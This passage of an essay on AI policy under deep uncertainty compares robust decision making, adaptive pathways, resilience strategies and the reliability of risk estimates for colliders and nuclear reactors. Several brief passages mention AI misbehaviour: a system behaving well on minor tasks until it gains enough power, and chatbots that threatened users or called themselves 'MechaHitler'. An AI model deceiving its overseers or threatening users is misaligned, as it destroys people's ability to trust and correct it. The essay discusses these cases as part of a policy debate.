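The ban never meets either limit. Unrestricted use is more robust for a government that could accept an expected loss of 15, while licensing is more robust for one that could accept 20. The government that tolerates more loss therefore ends up with the more cautious policy. Licensing starts with a higher expected loss than unrestricted use, but as the chance of ruin increases, its expected loss rises only half as fast. A government benefits from that slower rise only if its limit leaves enough room above the starting loss.

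The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap analysis searches only near the initial estimate. The search widens until it reaches the first unacceptable result, so it gives no information about what lies further away. An option that fails only in one small region near the estimate could therefore score worse than an option that succeeds only near the estimate. Sniedovich also argues that the formula is a version of the familiar worst-case rule, applied to a limited range.

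Ben-Haim argues that because α has no fixed upper limit, an analyst does not need to know the worst possible case, whereas the worst-case rule requires it. This changes how people use the two methods, but it does not answer the objection about distant possibilities. Searching outwards from an estimate makes sense when it comes from thousands of pump tests, but when it comes from a survey with a pedigree score of 5 out of 16, the truth could easily lie beyond the first failure. Analysts could repeat the calculation from several starting estimates, though this would move them towards the wider search used in RDM.

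### Adaptive pathways

A government can also plan a sequence of policies instead of committing to one permanently. In this approach, called adaptive pathways, planners work out when each measure would stop meeting its goals and which other measures would still be available then. They also choose signposts (conditions to monitor) and triggers (the readings at which the next step begins).

A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a flood barrier will fail once the sea has risen by 100 cm, and a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, work must begin by the time it has risen 80 cm. If it is rising by 2 cm a year, work must begin at 60 cm. Planners therefore need to monitor the speed of change as well as the level.

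The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, uses this approach to protect London from tidal flooding. The planners expected the sea to rise by about 90 cm by 2100 but also prepared for extreme water levels to rise by as much as 2.7 metres. They chose to maintain and raise the existing defences, set aside land for larger ones, and decide later in the century whether to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier. Building for the extreme case immediately would have wasted a great deal of money if water levels never rose that far.

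The Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. After a review in 2023, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The plan could accommodate this change because nobody had irreversibly committed to the original date.

The approach suits the Thames because the sea rises gradually and tide gauges measure it well. People also agree on how to measure sea level, whereas developers and regulators may disagree about which test result shows that an AI system is dangerous. If a dangerous ability appeared suddenly between two rounds of tests, the tests could trigger a response too late.

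### Do the chosen futures hide a probability?

RDM analysts often look for an option that does well in most of the futures they test. Critics object that counting futures gives each one equal weight, as if they were all equally likely. Suppose a loss of 40 or less is acceptable. Each choice in the example is then acceptable in two of the three futures. If analysts split the ruinous future into ruin by accident and ruin by misuse, with the same losses in each, a ban is acceptable in three of the four futures and the other choices in only two. If they split the harmless future instead, the ban comes last, even though the technology is exactly as dangerous as before.

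Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply. RDM analysts can test an option against many probability distributions instead of many individual futures. Some philosophers think that when evidence is thin, a reasonable person should hold a set of distributions in mind without believing that one of them is correct. On this view, the distributions are not rival guesses at a true answer, so saying that an option does well on most of them does not mean that it will probably do well.

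However, Mogensen and Thorstad note that supporters of RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists. The reply also fails when analysts count futures, since exactly one future will happen. If the weights are probabilities, analysts end up with the single estimate they were trying to avoid. For example, someone who thinks 1% and 20% are equally likely to be the right chance of ruin is in effect using 10.5%.

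Analysts can avoid much of the problem by reporting where the preferred option changes rather than how many futures favour it. The 14% boundary between unrestricted use and licensing stays the same however many scenarios analysts split the ruinous future into. But decision-makers still have to judge whether the chance of ruin is above 14%, so they still need a rough probability. Minimax regret does not count futures either, but a single extreme future can determine its result.

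### Is "good enough" the right standard?

Supporters of RDM generally recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough across a wide range of futures. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean ending a search at the first acceptable option to save the effort of looking further. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that this reason does not apply when the options are already available to compare. Someone who accepts any option that is good enough might choose one that does worse than another in every future. They suggest treating "good enough" as a minimum requirement and choosing among the options that meet it on other grounds.

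Their main argument for satisficing comes from voting theory. Suppose each plausible probability distribution counts as one vote for the option that does best under it, and a combined tax and subsidy gets 60% of the votes while a tax alone gets 40%. Dividing the combined policy into two versions, one with a larger subsidy and one with a smaller, could leave each with 30%, so the tax alone would win. Satisficing avoids this split because each distribution counts as a vote for every option that is good enough under it.

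The solution works only if the standard for "good enough" stays fixed, but a standard based on regret can change when someone adds an option, even one that nobody would choose. Suppose the example gains a fourth choice, closing every laboratory in the field, with losses of 80, 70 and 5. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody using minimax regret would choose it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the ruinous future from 20 to 5, which raises the largest regret from licensing to 55. The ban's largest regret is still 50, so minimax regret now selects the ban instead of licensing.

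Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit, especially for global catastrophes. They point out that if no policy could have prevented a climate disaster that made the planet uninhabitable, the regret would be zero, but the disaster would still be a catastrophe. With a fixed limit, a government could at least see that all its current options were unacceptable and that it should look for new ones.

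The result then depends on the largest loss considered acceptable. If that limit is 20, licensing is good enough in two of the three futures and the other choices in one each. If it is 50, the ban is good enough in all three and the others in only two. Mogensen and Thorstad are also unsure that satisficing is the best method, because other voting systems don't require a limit.

There is little evidence from experience to settle these questions. In 2020, Mogensen and Thorstad judged RDM too young to have a useful track record, since the results of many decisions it informs will take decades to emerge. Lempert and his colleagues had themselves written that whether RDM improves decisions would need to be tested empirically.

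### Has anyone tried this for AI?

RAND uses robust decision making (RDM) for water planning, energy and coastal resilience. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Mangin, Bluck and colleagues applied RDM to British state support for nuclear programmes. No one appears to have published a full RDM analysis of a policy against catastrophic AI risk, which would involve modelling many futures, searching for where the policy fails and revising it.

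RAND researchers have also compared such policies using a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can reconsider after seeing the group's answers (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The panel of 24 American experts could say which measures looked promising, but a survey does not test how a measure would perform in thousands of different futures.

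The online essay *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for using methods for deep uncertainty in AI policy. A more detailed proposal from 2026 would build an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could adapt the model to test their own plans. The futures might combine a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the destruction of its chip factories and various responses by the American and Dutch governments. A think tank could then find out which combinations would make its plan fail and prepare an alternative.

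The proposal lists several of its own risks. Think tanks that share a model may all repeat its mistakes, whereas separate plans might have failed in different ways. AI companies could use a public model to anticipate what the think tanks would do. Signposts may be hard to see if companies and governments keep their progress secret.

Modellers face a deeper difficulty in describing how one event leads to another. Robalino and Lempert could draw on established economic theory and fifty years of data. But experts do not agree on how an AI system's abilities would lead to a catastrophe, so modellers would need to include several rival accounts. If they used only one, all the tens of thousands of futures they generated would leave out the same mechanisms, and the large number could make the analysis look more thorough than it was.

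### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare for many AI futures without modelling them. They recommend avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI could cause a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
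2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. The institutions for that oversight will take years to build.

Their proposals include developer reports to government, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against theft, and hiring more technical experts. They also favour rules that officials can update easily. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have revised the threshold fairly quickly, while legislators would have needed to pass a new bill.

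The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify a measure's cost many times over. This expected-loss argument is open to the same objections as other calculations that multiply an uncertain probability by an enormous stake. The case for cheaper measures, such as whistleblower protection, does not depend on this argument.

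Critics might worry that officials with more power to regulate will use it too soon, or that a government could use it against its opponents. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures provide information and expertise, not new powers to give orders, and that elected bodies should oversee the agencies. They left broader emergency powers off their list partly because governments could abuse them.

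It is harder to decide what to do before the new capacity is ready. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also recommends responsive regulation, but says policymakers should have the means to act early and then scale up. Winter and Bullock prefer to hold off on restrictions, partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is weak evidence about a technology that could cause an irreversible disaster. If ruin is possible within the next few years, postponing restrictions leaves the technology unrestricted during that time, and even a well-staffed regulator might still be waiting for clear evidence when the damage occurs.

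Winter and Bullock reply that sweeping restrictions have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that people who want them should support capacity-building in the meantime. Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence could accept this without giving up their position, because a government would also need inspectors, secure reporting and technical staff to enforce one.

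## Building resilience and asking for evidence before restricting

Winter and Bullock would hold off on heavy restrictions while governments prepare. Other opponents of early restrictions go further and argue that the restrictions often make society less safe. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for this view in *Searching for Safety* (1988).

### Safety through trial and error

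Wildavsky contrasted two strategies. With anticipation, a central authority predicts a danger and prevents it, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. With resilience, people cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. In his chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky argued that resilience is the worse strategy only if officials know what will go wrong, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge.

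Resilience depends on resources that people can use against many dangers. Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* lists organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. A country with good laboratories and spare hospital beds can use them against a new virus or a chemical leak without having predicted either. *Risk and Safety* also cites Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Good health also helps people earn more, so comparisons of rich and poor people can overstate how much extra income improves safety.

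On this view, a restriction can remove safety as well as danger, because the same product often creates both. For example, banning a drug that would kill 10 patients a year and save 200 prevents 10 visible deaths but lets 200 patients die of their illness, almost unnoticed. Wildavsky therefore wanted regulators to judge a technology by its "net benefit", not by whether it does any harm. He also thought that a society that never lets its parts take risks loses the ability to adapt to new dangers.

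Reviewing Wildavsky's book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) accepted that people must take some risks to become safer. But he questioned Wildavsky's inference that new technologies must do more good than harm, since society kept getting safer despite new hazards. Short attributed some of the improvement to scientific research and public health monitoring, in which governments had anticipated dangers more actively than Wildavsky would have liked. He also objected that the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who profit from the trial, and that companies may put short-term profit ahead of learning.

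### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which can still mean transforming society. They expect AI to do so over decades, because organisations have to change before they can make good use of it. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods. If AI spreads as slowly, people should have time to notice failures and correct them.

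Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks well enough before deployment to rely on risk analysis or precaution, and they think existing probability estimates are too poorly grounded to guide policy. They also doubt that policymakers can find a compromise between the two main camps. Confining powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and make many services depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Making powerful models widely available would have the opposite advantages and drawbacks.

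They therefore prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. They sort measures for resilience into four groups:

| Purpose | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society generally | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Fund risk research, hire technical experts, require transparency | Still useful |
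| Prepare defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Still useful |
| Spread AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Might make it harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. That is slightly too generous, since even a useful early warning system costs money that a government could have spent elsewhere, but the regret should be small. They would also pursue the fourth group cautiously and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Changing course would be easier after splitting a regulator, which a government can reverse, than after the release of an open model, which it cannot withdraw.

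### What evidence is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. Governments would fund research into how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, and require companies to disclose more about use and failures. Officials assessing any other AI policy would also consider how it affects the evidence available. Open models, for instance, make it easier for outside researchers to study risks, while closed models make it easier for a developer to monitor how people use them.

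The example with three futures shows roughly how much evidence could be worth. At probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the best choice has an expected loss of 4.6. If a government could discover the true future before choosing, it would pick the best option for that future, and its expected loss would be only 1.55. Perfect evidence is therefore worth about 3 points. It is worth about 15 points if the chance of ruin is 20% and the chance of the manageable future stays at 9%. This is a good argument for research into the most serious dangers, but the evidence has this value only if it arrives before the damage is done.

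### Extraordinary interventions

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published a second essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It answered the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but thought that AI's dangers called for extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan place government measures on a spectrum, using three factors that make a measure more extraordinary:

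1. It restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen or demonstrated.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure can be extraordinary without involving all three factors, but it needs stronger justification the more of them it involves. The first factor also counts for more when a less restrictive alternative could address the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing before release low on the spectrum and call export controls on chips a modest intervention. They object much more strongly to licensing that would give a government continuing authority to decide which models anyone may release.

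Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that strict controls on AI could last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals can match the leading models within months. They propose using those months to strengthen defences. They also cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

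Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of successful resilience is cybersecurity. Researchers have long had free tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders knew their own systems better and used the tools to fix the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks unless governments invest in their defences. They suspect that governments have neglected this work because it requires many agencies to cooperate, while an executive order against a few companies looks much simpler.

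The three factors are useful for comparing measures, but the second suits misuse better than accidents. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer is at most indirectly responsible. If a developer loses control of its own system, it is directly responsible, so restricting the developer is less extraordinary on this test. Kapoor and Narayanan do not say how much evidence each factor should require. Two officials could agree that a licensing law involves two of the three factors and still disagree about whether a 5% chance of disaster justifies it.

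### When a demand for evidence prevents learning

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that demand too much evidence before acting will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some social effects are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI.

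Unprecedented failures are especially easy to overlook. Nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told the US Congress it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Recent critics of AI regulation have used similar language. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen researchers behind a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but neither the ties nor the similar wording shows that the critics are wrong about AI, since people also ask for evidence when they rightly doubt a warning.

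The most useful part of the paper is a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not necessarily a decisive one. They think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They propose 15 goals of this kind:

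| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institutions (1) | Create government institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems |
| Documentation (9) | Require developers to register their most advanced systems and document each system's intended behaviour, internal risk assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures |
| Accountability (2) | Give regulators the full documents and the public an edited version; let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
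| Risk-mitigation practices (3) | Label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents |

By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 measures at least in part as of February 2025, while Canada and the United Kingdom had adopted only one, the government institute. They want to make documentation compulsory because lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, where an opponent in court could find them. Without a legal duty, the companies that look hardest for dangers may create the most evidence against themselves.

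Critics might say that 15 duties are too many, or that reports will lead to tighter restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, including risk assessments. They also argue that if the reports do lead to restrictions, it will be because policymakers found the evidence persuasive. These are good answers, but the goals do not specify how much evidence a government needs before restricting a technology, so a regulator with all the documents could still face the same choice between licensing and a ban.

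### Are some risks too speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. They argue that a 10% estimate for nuclear war within a decade is different because it mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee, so more observations would not settle it. They consider the risk of catastrophic misalignment speculative, like the asteroid risk. Catastrophic misalignment is when an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions and causes a disaster.

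The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect much faster progress, rejects this category. It points out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Someone who knew the whole future would put the probability of a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe at 0% or 100%, and everyone else has to judge both with incomplete knowledge. The paper accepts that AI is the harder case, but only by degree.

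The AI Futures Project also argues that "speculative" would be a dangerous category for risks even if it made sense. In early March 2020, some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. The AI Futures Project compares this with treating deep uncertainty about AI as proof of safety. It acknowledges that other warnings, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, came to nothing.

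Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly say that governments should neglect speculative risks, and the forecasters acknowledge that they are inferring this view. Calling a risk speculative could equally mean that researchers should study it first, as astronomers did with YR4. But astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and a reliable way to measure the asteroid's path. A government that expects dangerous AI much sooner also needs to decide what to do while the research continues.

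Narayanan and Kapoor also worry less because they expect organisations to give AI systems important responsibilities only after the systems have proved reliable in less important work. The AI Futures Project replies that the least careful companies may set the pace, and cites an update to the chatbot Grok that led it to call itself "MechaHitler". A dangerous system might also behave well in minor tasks until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct.

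### What both sides would do now

Despite these disagreements, both groups want transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more international cooperation. Casper and colleagues' goals cover the first three. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". People who expect slow progress can support incident reporting because it helps companies learn from mistakes, while people who fear a sudden disaster can support it because it provides early warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan observed in 2026 that the US federal government had still taken no concrete action on the transparency and auditing rules that both sides favour.

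Narayanan and Kapoor's biggest disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about whether to spread powerful AI more widely. They think this makes society more resilient. The AI Futures Project doubts it, and asks whether a government could more easily cut off money to terrorists with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It adds that most proposed limits target large companies or involve agreements between countries, and need not prohibit open models.

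### When there is no recovery

Wildavsky recognised a limit to resilience ten years before *Searching for Safety*. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if a society were so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

In the example with three futures, suppose a resilience programme adds 1 point of loss in every future but halves the damage from unrestricted use. If the chance of ruin is 20%, unrestricted use with the programme has an expected loss of 12.8, compared with 20.5 for licensing. But if ruin is irreversible and the programme halves only the manageable damage, the expected loss is 22.8, and licensing does better.

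Recent work on resilience often concerns disasters that people can survive. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) argues that countries able to absorb frequent AI accidents could overtake rivals that developed advanced AI first. He focuses on futures between abundance and extinction, where accidents reduce the benefits of AI but people can carry on.

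Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of resilience includes both recovery and measures that stop a shock from causing harm, such as screening orders for dangerous biological materials. Those measures could help against an irreversible disaster, but they require some of the foresight that Wildavsky thought officials usually lacked, because someone has to know which materials to screen. The AI Futures Project adds that AI-based defences could fail completely if the defenders' own systems were misaligned too.

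How much justification a restriction needs also depends on whether milder measures would work. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a precautionary restriction less extraordinary when no milder measure could deal with the risk. Better email filters and staff training are milder measures against phishing, but there may be none against a disaster from which nobody could recover.

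## Do numerical estimates of unprecedented disasters carry information?

How far a government should go to prevent an unrecoverable disaster depends partly on how likely the disaster is. People who favour expected-loss calculations would rather have a rough estimate than none. Their critics think a number unsupported by evidence does harm, because officials may treat it as a measurement. Physicists, nuclear engineers and virologists have estimated probabilities for disasters that had not yet happened, and some of those estimates have since faced serious criticism or new evidence.

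### The case against such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to cite a reference class, a group of similar past events like those insurers use. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

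A forecaster can also work from an accepted theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can use physics to extrapolate from the thousands of smaller impacts they have observed. No comparable theory links progress in AI to extinction.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which a sceptic might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that the usual scoring methods hardly penalise people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

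That result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. The forecaster will almost certainly see none of them happen, but if the 1% were right, at least one would happen about 95% of the time. A test of only rare events could therefore expose the exaggeration, but it would not show that the forecaster's skill carries over to AI.

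Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and that a forecaster's hunch is not an explanation. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They also doubt that people interpret the numbers the same way. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

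### The reply

Defenders of forecasting argue that people who refuse to give a number still make a judgement about the risk but leave it unstated. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That conclusion is hard to reach without some view of how large the risk is now and how much a restriction would change it.

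Price adds that risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities based on expert opinion. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, for example, had no large trials to rely on. Doing nothing is also a choice, so nobody can put off choosing until better figures are available.

Numerical estimates also make it easier to see when forecasters change their minds. On Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Some articles published in those weeks confidently predicted that Russia would not invade. But there have been many wars, and news about this one arrived daily. The example is good evidence for forecasting when relevant news keeps arriving, which is not the situation Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

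### Colliders

Some published probabilities were not based on any calculation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts that before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 magazine interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Los Alamos analysis contained convincing arguments against the danger but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

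Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started work, members of the public worried that its collisions could destroy the Earth. Physicists calculated probabilities for such a disaster. The scenario that reviewers examined most closely involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many "strange" quarks. A negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, until it had converted the whole planet.

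In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to doubt every step. They also used the Moon as a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit it for about five billion years and caused some 10^28 energetic collisions between iron nuclei. The Moon has survived, which limits how likely such collisions are to produce a dangerous strangelet.

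This kind of argument gives an upper bound on a risk, not an estimate of it, and the true risk may be zero. The strength of the bound depends on how closely natural events resemble the experiment and how often they have occurred. Another feared scenario was a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. About 10^47 collisions comparable to those at RHIC had already occurred close enough for their effects to have reached the Earth, while physicists planned only 2 × 10^11 at RHIC. That put the risk from RHIC below about 2 in 10^36.

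The bounds for strangelets were much weaker because they depended on how strangelets would form and move. In the first version of its review, the Brookhaven group gave bounds from about 2 in 10 billion to about 1 in 10,000, depending on the assumptions, and described even the weakest as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A separate group, which included CERN physicists, used the observed rate of supernovae to derive a bound of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. They concluded it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years.

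Kent multiplied these bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. The supernova bound still allowed 120 expected deaths, and he thought no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The claim about 500 million years was wrong, because that period contains 50 million ten-year runs, and at the bound, one catastrophe would be expected among them. Kent also used a British standard for radioactive waste, which accepts at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. Scaled up to the death of everyone on Earth, it gives a limit of about 10^-15 a year.

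In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how the Brookhaven group had gone wrong. Under the group's most pessimistic assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. If the chance at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays should have made only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

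After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group (Jaffe and colleagues) withdrew the reassurance, said they would not try to judge what risk was acceptable, and rested their case on theory instead. They also accepted that unlikely assumptions could invalidate the bounds. For example, strangelets might decay in space before reaching a star, yet last long enough to do harm on Earth. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) examined how such bounds could fail. He understood that the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

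Five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the argument that it was safe. Ord and colleagues explain that people can only look back from a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if planets were usually destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The new bound was reassuring, but the collider had already operated for five years with a flawed safety argument.

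A 2003 safety study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Nobody had observed this evaporation. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the study became somewhat less convincing a year later, when two physicists, one of them a leading authority on the effect, wrote that it was still an open question whether real black holes radiate.

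Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore assumed that Hawking was wrong and asked how fast such a black hole would grow. The LHC could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions that strengthened gravity at very short distances. The growth rate then depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar form:

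- If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow dangerous.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made similar black holes in white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, and destroyed them. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano used the worst plausible value for any quantity they were unsure of. They concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. In CERN's own review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues also found no danger.

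In a talk at Oxford, Mangano put the probability of disaster below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), although physicists had published no such calculation. A figure that small adds little, since the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger. Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but found a gap in it. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

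A new machine also needs a new safety check. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) reworked the black hole argument for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

### Nuclear reactors

Reactors have had accidents, so people can compare the calculated accident rates with the record. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) makes this comparison for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation. The table uses the highest of the usual calculated rates.

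| | Calculated rate per reactor-year | Expected number | Observed number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 2 to 4 |

The lower observed numbers count the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one event. On that count, chance would produce at least three core-damage events about 8% to 19% of the time, so the pessimistic rate could be right. Chance would produce two or more large releases only about 0.5% to 1% of the time. Sornette and colleagues warn against broad conclusions from so few accidents. The calculated rates are also for light-water reactors, and Chernobyl's reactor was a different, Soviet design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves one large release, which would happen by chance about 10% to 14% of the time.

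Raju (2016) uses Bayesian methods to reach a more confident conclusion in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*. Raju found that the accident record rules out the industry's calculated accident rates at a very high confidence level, even after allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between periods and regions. The result depends on simplifying assumptions about how accidents are distributed, but there is little support in the record for the lowest calculated rates.

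Smaller accidents provide more data. Sornette and colleagues compared the losses from 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009 with a curve from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Events that cost more than a billion dollars were about a hundred times more frequent than the curve implied. Among the 99 events, a loss ten times larger was only about five times rarer. Part of the hundredfold gap may arise because the events include some at facilities other than power stations.

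The models also considered only unintentional failures and treated each reactor separately, whereas the tsunami at Fukushima struck several reactors together. Yet engineers mainly use these models to find a plant's weak points and compare possible repairs. After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, which is consistent with engineers having found many of the right weak points, although other safety measures may explain the drop. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, similarly consider the method weakest at estimating the overall level of risk, and recommend combining it with accident statistics.

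### Escapes of altered viruses

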